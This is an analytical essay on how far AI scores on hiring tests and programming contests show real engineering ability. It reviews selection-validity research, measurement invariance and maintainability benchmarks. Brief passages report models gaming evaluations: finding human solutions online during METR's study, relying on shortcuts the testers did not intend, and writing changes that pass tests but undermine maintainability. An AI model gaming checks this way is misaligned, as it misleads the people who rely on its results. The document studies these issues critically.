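A score "higher than any human candidate" on a hiring test beats everyone who applied for one kind of job at one company, but not necessarily every human, even under the two-hour limit. Many of the world's top performance engineers have never applied to Anthropic, whereas AtCoder invites the previous year's strongest contestants to its finals. On Hume's third test, one of Anthropic's current engineers did better than any applicant had. Still, Anthropic pays well and attracts many excellent programmers, so someone who beats all the applicants is at least a very strong engineer in this speciality.

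Outsiders also have to trust the companies, because keeping a test private stops models from learning the answers but prevents anyone else from checking the scores or judging how hard the questions are. A company that sells AI models has a reason to publicise the comparison that makes its models look best, as Anthropic did when it put the record in the main text and the parallel attempts in a footnote. But the companies also disclosed most of the reasons for caution. Hume reported that the best applicant had used Claude and that people were ahead when there was no time limit, and OpenAI published the failures along with the interview scores. These disclosures make it unlikely that either company invented or badly distorted its results, and the more serious uncertainty is about what the scores mean.

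One reason to trust the tests is that the people who wrote them do the job themselves and had good reason to make them accurate, since Anthropic would have to work with whoever passed. The take-home requires applicants to understand an unfamiliar machine, build tools to see what their program is doing, and decide which improvement to try next. Judging by Hume's early hires, the score seems to have predicted useful work, at least in people, although Anthropic can't know how well the applicants it turned down would have done. If a company would hire someone largely because of their score on this test, it seems arbitrary to dismiss the test when a model gets the top score.

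This defence holds for the part of the job that the test covers. Opus 4.5's result was good evidence that AI could match or beat strong applicants at making a short, clearly specified program run faster, work that Anthropic had been paying people to do. But that is a small part of the job, which weakens the broad claim. Anthropic said in its announcement that the test doesn't measure collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years. These omissions are a clear case of construct underrepresentation.

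The job has also changed since Hume designed the test. According to Hume, Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do, but more of their work is now difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis and finding ways to verify that systems are correct. They also make Claude's code simpler and more elegant. This suggests that a low cycle count is not enough to make a program good, because other engineers have to understand and change it later. Hume adds that these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared knowledge of the company's systems. A two-hour, automatically scored test will therefore tend to leave out the work Anthropic still most needs people to do.

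## Why a test that selects good human engineers may mislead about AI

Anthropic's take-home test seems to have identified good engineers, but a model that scores higher than every applicant may not be a better engineer than they are. Employers have seen the link between test scores and job performance only in people, and even in people it is weaker than many employers assume.

### How well hiring tests predict job performance

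Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. For each method, they estimated the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. Psychologists used these estimates for more than two decades, until Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many were 0.10 to 0.20 too high.

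The error arose because earlier researchers applied a large statistical adjustment to many studies that needed only a small one. An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it used the test to choose them, the low scorers are missing and the correlation is weaker than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. When an employer takes the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores falls to 60% of what it was, and the usual adjustment raises the correlation by about two-thirds. But around 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Their scores had nearly the full spread, so the adjustment should usually have been less than 10%.

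*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The table shows three of them, and its last column converts each new estimate into the chance that the higher scorer of two applicants also does better in the job.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
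|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |

The percentages come from a formula that Dunlap published in 1994 and that *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* explains. If r is the correlation, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.3, an employer who always picks the higher scorer of two applicants gets the better worker six times in ten, compared with five in ten by tossing a coin. This helps a company that hires hundreds of people, but the scores are weak evidence of which of two particular applicants is better.

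Some researchers think the revision went too far. Employers often check a test they have already used for hiring, and in that case the larger adjustment may be right. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) continue the dispute in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*. Even the old figure of 0.54 for work samples means that the higher scorer of two people has only a 68% chance of being the better worker.

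A test's modest correlation with job performance matters most when judging the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 people take a work sample whose correlation with job performance is 0.33. The top scorer will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average on the test, but their expected job performance is only 0.33 × 3.2, or about 1.1 standard deviations above average. That is better than about 86% of the group, so well over a hundred people may be better at the job. Beating the record on a hiring test therefore doesn't show that a model is better at the job than the best engineer who took it. Anthropic's test may predict performance better than most, but Hume's account gives no correlation for it.

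### Norvig's remark about contest winners

Programming contests have a worse reputation with some employers than work samples do, largely because of a remark by Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. Google had used machine learning to find which employee traits correlated with good performance. *Berksons paradox* (2015) quotes Norvig as saying that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". He suggested that winners are used to finding a quick solution and moving on, while the job rewards slower, more careful people. If this were right, a contest win might even be a bad sign about an AI system.

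Norvig later took the remark back. He said the correlation had appeared in a small initial set of data and disappeared when Google gathered more. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some chance correlations and can make up a story to explain them.

In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead for Google's contest Code Jam, gives further reasons to doubt the finding. He recalls that the study recorded only whether people had taken part in contests, so the winner of a major tournament counted the same as someone who had lost an easy regional round. This doesn't match Norvig's word "winner", and Furrow admits that part of his account is hearsay. But he experienced Google's hiring first-hand in the early 2000s, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result, and got an internship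 after a single phone interview. He thinks Google gave contests too much weight.

Giving contests weight in hiring can produce a negative correlation between contest skill and engineering skill among employees, even if the two are unrelated among applicants. Suppose nine people apply for a job, each with a contest skill of 1, 2 or 3 and an engineering skill of 1, 2 or 3, and every combination occurs once. The company hires the six whose two skills add up to at least 4.

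| Contest skill | Average engineering skill, all applicants | Average engineering skill, people the company hires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Contest skill and engineering skill are uncorrelated among the applicants, but their correlation is −0.5 among the people the company hires. Someone with a contest skill of 1 needs an engineering skill of 3 to get in, while someone with a contest skill of 3 can get in with any engineering skill. The contest experts therefore look like the worst engineers in the company, although they are no worse than the average applicant. *Berksons paradox*, named after the statisticians' term for this effect, finds a correlation of −0.48 in a similar example with scores out of 100.

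The effect can also hide a real connection. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated applicants whose scores on two tests correlated at 0.50. Among the half with the highest combined scores, the correlation fell to 0.05. They also found the effect in real data on 1,787 Belgian medical and dental students, who had been admitted on the basis of a combination of tests. The students' scores in science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13, compared with an estimated 0.46 among all applicants.

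Employers don't add up skills so mechanically, but any process that lets a strength make up for a weakness has a similar effect. Norvig described a second odd finding in a 2009 book, which *Interviewing* (2010) quotes. Among the people Google hired, getting the worst possible score in one interview was among the best predictors of success, probably because someone with that score was hired only if another interviewer was extremely impressed.

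The weight an employer gives each skill also matters. In *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015), Erik Bernhardsson simulated applicants whose contest skill had a slight positive correlation with what the job required. When the company hired perfectly, the correlation among its employees was still almost 0.2. When it overvalued contest skill, the correlation became negative.

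Norvig's final position, that Google's larger data set showed no correlation, is therefore compatible with contest skill being a fairly good sign of engineering ability among programmers in general. It gives no reason to think that practicing for contests makes people worse engineers, or that a contest win should count against an AI. It does show that a correlation depends on how people came to be in the sample, and AI models reach their scores very differently from both applicants and employees.

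### What the same score means for a person and a model

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the formal definition of measurement invariance to AI. A test meets it if

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A person and a model with the same ability should therefore have the same chance of each possible score.

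Sühr and colleagues use a simple model to show how the condition can fail:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on one question or task, ξ is ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on ability, ε is random error, and α is the average score at zero ability. If α or λ differs between people and AI models, the same score reflects different levels of ability.

Suppose that, apart from random error, people's contest scores are 100 plus 50 times their general programming ability, so a person with an ability of 6 scores 400. A developer then trains a model on so many contest problems that its score rises by 100 while its general ability stays the same. The model's score is now 200 plus 50 times its ability, so it needs an ability of only 4 to score 400. An employer who applies the formula for people to that score will overestimate the model's ability as 6.

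Among people, scores like these also indicate skills that the test doesn't measure. Someone who does well on a four-hour programming test has usually spent years writing programs, which also meant finding bugs, reading other people's code, and dealing with the consequences of their own bad decisions. The same practice improved both their test score and these other skills, so an employer can infer the skills from the score. Similarly, Furrow says that contests give people a lot of experience with simple things they will do all the time at work.

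A developer can raise a model's test score without giving it the other experience that a person with that score usually has. Many human applicants also practise interview puzzles, which makes their scores a poorer guide to their other skills, but a person can solve only a limited number of puzzles and does other things in between. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on millions of worked contest solutions. An employer comparing it with Qwen3.5 who chose the higher contest score, a rule that works for people, would have picked the model that was weaker at engineering.

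A rule fitted to people can also make models look worse than they are. GPT-4o had a beginner's Codeforces rating but solved about half of the HackerRank Astra projects, which few human beginners could do. A model learns from an enormous amount of published code and documentation, so it can know a lot about ordinary software and still be bad at contests. We therefore can't conclude, just because the rule fails for models, that a given model is better or worse than its score suggests.

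There is some direct evidence that similar contest scores have reflected different mixes of skills in AI and people. In 2025, o3-mini made more logic errors than people with similar ratings, but fewer errors in writing out the code. Nobody has published the same comparison for the systems that won in 2026. It would be hard to make for a system that solves every problem, because there would be no failures to compare.

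### Human tests given to language models

Most research on whether human tests work for language models concerns personality and attitudes. Personality questionnaires usually include pairs of opposites, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both statements in a pair, which shifted their answers by as much as 1.5 points. Their answers also did not group into the five traits the questionnaire measures in people, even where the usual consistency check looked good. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that either these models lacked personality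 in the human sense or the tests measured something else in them.

Other researchers checked whether scores predict what models do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared their scores on each test with their behaviour on one related task. The models' ranking on a test was not a valid guide to their ranking on the task, and Sühr and colleagues cite this as evidence that these tests don't carry over to models. Because each test was paired with only one task, a different task might have given a better match.

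These findings are weaker evidence about coding tests than they may seem. A model can agree that it is talkative without being talkative, but it can pass hidden tests only by writing a program that works. The AtCoder winner can clearly solve hard algorithm problems, but it is unclear what else it can do. The attitude tests are relevant mainly because they show that a score that predicts behaviour in people may not predict it in models.

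*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on testing language models, reports that top reasoning models such as o3 reached human-level accuracy on tests of ability but often relied on shortcut rules that the testers had not intended. If the problems no longer had the feature a shortcut depends on, the model would become less accurate, but a person who had scored equally well by using the intended rule would not. Contest organisers make shortcuts difficult by writing new problems and testing programs on hidden inputs, so this objection is weaker for a contest win than for a score on a fixed set of questions.

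A more general problem is that two inferences can each be sound without justifying the conclusion people draw by combining them. A high contest score shows skill in designing algorithms, and people with that skill tend to be good engineers. These claims do not establish that a model with a high contest score is a good engineer, because the evidence for the second claim comes from people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies combining inferences in this way.

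Even within one population, a contest score could be a fair measure of algorithm skill, and algorithm skill a fair predictor of engineering performance, without the score predicting engineering performance at all. If the score has a correlation of 0.6 with the skill, and the skill has a correlation of 0.6 with performance, the correlation between score and performance can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. The lower limit is 0.6 × 0.6 − (1 − 0.6²). A score that predicts nothing is unlikely in people, since employers have some direct experience of how contest medallists turn out. They would have to collect that experience again for a new kind of model.

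### When the test is a sample of the work

Defenders of the test results can avoid all these problems by not making a prediction. If a company needs a program to run in fewer cycles and a model delivers one that does, the company has what it wanted and can check that the program works. It doesn't matter whether the model's skill resembles a person's, whether the test has measurement invariance, or how well scores predict anything.

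Personnel psychologists have long made a similar distinction between using a test as a sign of an underlying trait the job requires and using it as a sample of the work itself (Sackett et al., 2023). The revised estimates favour samples, since tests built around a particular job tend to predict performance in it better than general measures of ability or personality.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that a claim about an AI system needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. In its example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook needs fairly little further evidence, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert needs much more.

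When a claim is only about what the test measured, they say, just two conditions need much attention. The tasks must cover the kind of work in the claim, and the result must hold outside the test. For Anthropic's take-home, the claim would be that a model can make short, clearly specified programs run faster. One program on one imaginary chip is a small sample of this work, but GPT-5.6 also did well at such work on OpenAI's own chips. The claim is well supported, and it is only about making such programs faster, so it doesn't depend on whether AI "really" has an engineer's skill.

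A claim that a model will do well on a task other than the test needs evidence that test scores predict results on that task. For example, a claim that the model with the best take-home score will be good at finding why a training run failed needs evidence that models with higher take-home scores find more such causes. This evidence has to come from models, because the correlation in people may not hold for them. A claim about general programming ability needs more evidence, including that scores track other measures of that ability and not something else, such as practice on similar problems.

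The direct argument therefore covers only the tasks that the test fairly samples. Hiring tests rarely sample a whole job, and Anthropic's leaves out most of what its performance engineers do. An employer can accept this when testing people, because a person who does well on the sampled tasks can probably learn to do the rest. A model's score is equally good evidence of how well it does the sampled tasks, but how well the score predicts performance on other tasks is unknown until somebody measures it. Even in people, a correlation of 0.33 between work samples and job performance suggests that the rest of the job depends on a good deal that the sample misses.

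Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week speeding up programs like those in the test. Even if a model could do all of that work instantly and perfectly, the other 30 hours of work would remain, so the engineer could get at most one-third more done each week. To find out whether the model could also do the other 30 hours of work, the company would have to try it on those tasks.

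## Maintaining software over months and years

A contest program is no longer needed once the judge has marked it, and nobody returns to a take-home solution a year later to add a feature. Commercial software can last for decades. The engineers who maintain it must understand their way through a codebase (all of a project's code) that may be too large for anyone to know in full. They must change one part without breaking another and keep the code easy to change again. They also have to deal with the consequences of their own earlier decisions, whereas a two-hour test ends before most bad decisions cause trouble.

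### A change that works but makes the next one harder

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task from a real C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The task was to write one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to the error output, and to make every warning use it. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the other lines straight to the error output.

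The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But suppose the developers later decide to send warnings to a file instead of the screen. If every line goes through LOG_WARNING, they only have to change that function. With Opus 4.8's version, the same edit would send the first line of each long warning to the file and leave the rest on the screen. Someone would have to notice this, then find and correct every long warning, although the original job was meant to make such edits easy.

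Shortcuts like this can slow later work too gradually for a short test to detect. In a hypothetical example, a careful programmer takes 60 minutes over every change. A careless one takes 50 minutes over the first but leaves the code a little messier each time, so that each change takes an assumed 2% longer than the one before. After 18 changes, the careless programmer has still spent less time in total, so a test that ended after ten would wrongly favor that programmer. By the hundredth, a single change takes the careless programmer almost six hours, and the total has reached 260 hours, compared with 100 for the careful one.

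### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, try to foresee maintenance problems when they review a patch (a proposed change). A patch is mergeable if they would accept it, which is a higher standard than passing tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Most of the tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, attempted the tasks without seeing the maintainers' tests, and passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time.

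METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none of them mergeable, although four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or similar matters. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for a whole task. Four patches are too few to establish a rate, though. If half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about one time in 16.

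METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is stronger evidence because actual maintainers reviewed the patches, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, and 265 of those patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, but accepted only 68% of them, so even previously merged patches often fail a second review.

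To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below the scores from automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing patches. They rejected some patches for poor style, but in other cases the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

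The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's objections and try again. METR thinks better instructions could probably remove many of the faults. But it made the review easier by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in every test-passing patch it had reviewed in 2025. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening over time, but these largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at the time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we can infer little from the acceptance rates about the models of late 2026.

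### FrontierCode 2.0

Newer evidence on whether AI-written code can be merged comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, and the model has to work out the rest from the existing code, as a new contributor would.

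For each task, the developer writes a list of criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing them is serious enough to reject the change. According to Lu and colleagues, hidden tests check that the change does what it should, and other checks look for damage to the rest of the project. The model's own tests must fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't be detecting it. The grading also limits which files the model may change and how much it may add. An AI reviewer judges qualities such as readability and design against written instructions. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. In the LOG_WARNING task, for example, mixing the two ways of printing a long warning fails a blocker.

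Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, spread over 67% more files. It also gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, when a user reports a bug in one part of the code, a thorough engineer will also find and fix the same bug in a similar part. The table shows some of Cognition's published scores, with each model at its best reasoning setting.

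| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Drop from 1.1 to 2.0, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

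Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is the share of its changes that passed every blocker, and so were mergeable, multiplied by the average mark of those changes. The mergeable share is therefore at least 49.1%, and would be exactly 49.1% only if every passing change got full marks. If the passing changes averaged 90%, the share was about 55%. Experienced maintainers designed the jobs to be hard.

A good human engineer wouldn't score 100% either. The maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because Cognition's checks often exposed subtle faults in the originals. Some of those human changes might well have failed a blocker. Without human scores on the same tasks, the AI score of 49.1% can't show whether AI is better or worse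 than the best maintainers.

A perfect contest result reveals little about this kind of work. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both got full marks on three years of IOI tasks, but GPT-6 Astra is more than 16 points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0.

Cognition has an interest in the results because it trains and sells its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted that model partly by citing its 50.0% score on version 1.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored less than half that and fell behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, so Cognition probably didn't design the new version to favour its own model. But the company keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check whether the criteria are reasonable.

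Scores on FrontierCode have risen quickly. On the hardest 50 tasks of the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Any argument from current scores that AI can't write mergeable code may be out of date within months.

### Repeated changes to the same code

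When maintainers accept a patch, they are predicting that they can maintain the code. Neither METR's reviews nor FrontierCode followed the code afterwards to check this prediction. Other researchers have designed tests in which AI agents build on their own earlier work, so a poor early decision can cause trouble later in the same test.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents on 36 problems whose requirements grow in stages. At each stage, or checkpoint, the agent has to extend the program it wrote earlier. The requirements force it to make decisions about the program's overall design but don't prescribe the internal structure. No agent completed any problem from beginning to end, and the best passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints.

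Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. By their measures, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and its structure had decayed twice as much. The human projects also deteriorated as people changed them, but less often and by smaller amounts. The comparison covers only code quality, so we can't use it to estimate how many checkpoints a person would have passed. The human projects may also be better than average, since people are more likely to abandon badly written ones before anyone studies them. Models have improved a lot since the benchmark appeared in March 2026, so the 14.8% figure may be out of date for the best of them.

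Five or six stages is a short history for software. In the example of the careful and careless programmers, the careless one would still have looked faster at that point. The agents ran into trouble much sooner, which suggests that many of their failures came from ordinary mistakes in the stage they were working on, as well as from the slow build-up of messy code.

The SWE-CI benchmark starts from real projects instead. In each task, the agents get an old version of a project and tests from a later version that the old code fails. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which uses data from the benchmark, describes a cycle in which one agent, the "architect", reads the test failures and the code and writes down what needs to change, and a second agent, the "programmer", makes the changes. The benchmark software then reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats until everything passes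 or the agents reach a limit. The published release has 226 tasks.

*SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models from eight providers and found that they still struggled to maintain code quality over many rounds. They had particular difficulty avoiding regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Even rare regressions add up in a project that changes every day. If each change an agent makes has an independent 2% chance of causing a regression, the chance of at least one regression over 100 changes is 87%.

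The agents had an easier job than real maintainers in one way, because the tests from the later version showed them how the project would change. Real maintainers have to prepare for next year's requirements without knowing what they will be. Unlike the agents in SlopCodeBench, these agents started with code that people had written, so they did not cause all of their difficulties themselves.

### How long a task AI can finish

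METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, concerns the length of single tasks. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to complete the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. The model itself may take much less time.

The standard calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is then:

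P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when the task length t equals h. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, chosen for simple arithmetic, the model succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is a tenfold increase each year. A work week is far longer than the seven hours of AtCoder's Algorithm final, so it is no longer plausible that AI wins contests only because they are short.

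Long time horizons used to be hard to estimate because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* noted. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR estimated how long people would need for those tasks, so the human times are less certain than those for the shorter tasks.

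A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line, so this problem affects the early history of the measure more than recent gains. We can't tell from these tasks whether the line stays straight for tasks that take weeks.

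For maintenance, the more serious limitation is how METR judges success. In 2025, it estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour. With b at 1, the formula gives a 43% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% that METR found with automatic tests on the two open-source projects. Yet none of the patches METR reviewed from those projects was mergeable. A model with a horizon of a week on automatically scored tasks may have a much shorter one for work that a maintainer would accept.

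Progress is clearest on tasks that a program can check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at such tasks. The November update also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm. Designing a large program has this problem, because it may take a year of changes to find out whether the design was good.

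A working year is about 50 weeks, so at the reported rate the time horizon would grow from a week to a year in about 20 months. Even a one-year horizon wouldn't establish that AI could maintain a project for a year. Maintenance is mostly a long series of small jobs, many well within the present horizon. It is difficult because each job affects later ones, and a model can do well on separate tasks without having to deal with those effects.

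### Whether readable code matters if AI maintains it

Maintainers reject some patches for faults that would mainly bother a human reader. Defenders of AI code can reply that these standards will matter less once AI does the maintenance. AI models read and write code much faster than people and may be able to process more of a program at once. If the LOG_WARNING change causes trouble later, an agent can find and fix every long warning in the project within minutes. METR accepts that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. If they do, a study based on today's maintainers would underestimate how useful the agents are.

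This reply works for some standards, such as formatting. Spacing doesn't affect how a program runs, and a model can probably handle an unusual layout better than a person can. But ignoring formatting standards saves little work, because ordinary tools can format code automatically.

Other standards protect whoever changes the code next, whether a person or a machine. An agent can fix the long warnings quickly only if it realises they need fixing, and it couldn't learn from reading the LOG_WARNING function that some lines bypass it. Tests may become even more important, because an agent working without supervision depends on them to find out what it has broken. In 2025, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that such standards would stop mattering, since meeting them seems useful as projects grow larger and more complicated.

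Reading all the code before each change is impractical for the largest projects. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text). At about ten tokens per line, reading all of stdlib-js once would cost around $640. In a well-organised project, an AI or a person can safely make a change after reading only a small part of the code.

SWE-CI partly tests the reply, because it defines maintainability as whether the program still works correctly after later changes, regardless of a human reader's taste. The models still struggled, but this doesn't prove that cleaner code would have helped them. To find out, researchers could ask the same agent to make the same series of changes to two versions of a program that behave identically, one tidy and one messy. If the agent did equally well on both, much of the case for human standards would no longer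 hold, at least for projects that only AI will maintain.

Most companies don't yet have such projects. As long as people are responsible for a system, they need to be able to understand it, and Hume reports that Anthropic's performance engineers spend some of their time simplifying Claude's code. For these companies, a change that only an AI can follow is a problem today, even if it later stops being one.

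### What nobody has followed for long enough

Researchers have measured whether maintainers would accept a single change, how well agents handle a few extensions to their own programs, and how often models finish jobs that would take a person about a week. Nobody can yet know how well a program works after the best current models have maintained it for several years. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so there can't yet be even a one-year record of its work.

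Researchers can avoid part of the delay by having an agent work through a project's past changes. An agent can complete in days a series of changes that took a human team five years, and SWE-CI already does something similar on a smaller scale. But the agent may know what happened next. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human solution online several times, and METR had to exclude those attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that runs flagged for similar internet use score zero on that benchmark. Cutting off the internet wouldn't be enough for a well-known project, because a model may have seen later versions of the project in training.

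A real maintenance record would cover a succession of models, each inheriting code from earlier ones, since few companies would keep the same model for years while better ones came out. The record would still be a fair test of whether a company can hand maintenance over to AI, because human teams also change over the years. But it would be a poor test of any one model, especially the newest, whose mistakes would have had the least time to show.

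## Unclear requirements and work with other people

Contest organisers fix each problem's inputs, output, limits and test of success in advance. Engineers rarely get such a complete description at work, and they often have to get the missing details from people who haven't thought about them.

Suppose a clinic manager writes to the engineer who maintains the booking system: "Patients keep missing appointments. Can we send them reminders?" Writing code to send a text message might take an afternoon, but the request leaves many decisions open. The table lists some of them and who or what could settle each one.

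| Open decision | Who or what could settle it |
|---|---|
| Texts, emails or both | The manager, who pays for the texts |
| How long before the appointment to send the reminder | Past records of when patients cancel |
| What to send someone who booked an hour ago | The engineer |
| What happens if the clinic moves an appointment after the reminder has gone out | The existing code, then the manager |
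| Whether the message may name the department, since a relative may read it | Whoever is responsible for privacy |
| Whether a reply of "can't come" cancels the appointment | The receptionists, who have to fill the gap |
| Who finds out if the messages stop going out | The engineer |
| How to tell whether the reminders work | The manager |

The manager may also have asked for the wrong thing. If patients miss appointments because nobody answers the phone when they try to cancel, reminders won't help much.

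A good engineer would look up what they can in the code and records, decide small matters alone, and ask the manager only about the few where a mistake would cause serious problems. Guessing everything is risky even for someone who guesses well. With ten independent decisions and a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Talking to other people takes up a large part of a developer's job. In *Today Was a Good Day* (2019), Meyer, Barr and colleagues analysed nearly 6,000 survey responses from developers at Microsoft. The developers reported spending about an hour and a half of an average day writing code and about as long in meetings. Fixing bugs, testing, email and helping colleagues filled much of the rest. These figures are self-reported, come from one company and predate coding agents, and some of the meetings were probably unnecessary.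 Even so, a programming contest tests only a small part of these developers' work.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI handles unclear requests by removing information from clear ones, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each bug report as a short summary without most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full report and answered questions only from that report. If the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information.

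In one experiment, each model received either a full report or a summary and could ask the user questions. The researchers varied the instructions. The neutral version told the model that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success. An ideal model would always ask when it had the summary and never when it had the full report.

| Model | Did not ask when details were missing, neutral instructions | Did not ask when details were missing, strongest instructions | Asked when nothing was missing, strongest instructions |
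|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

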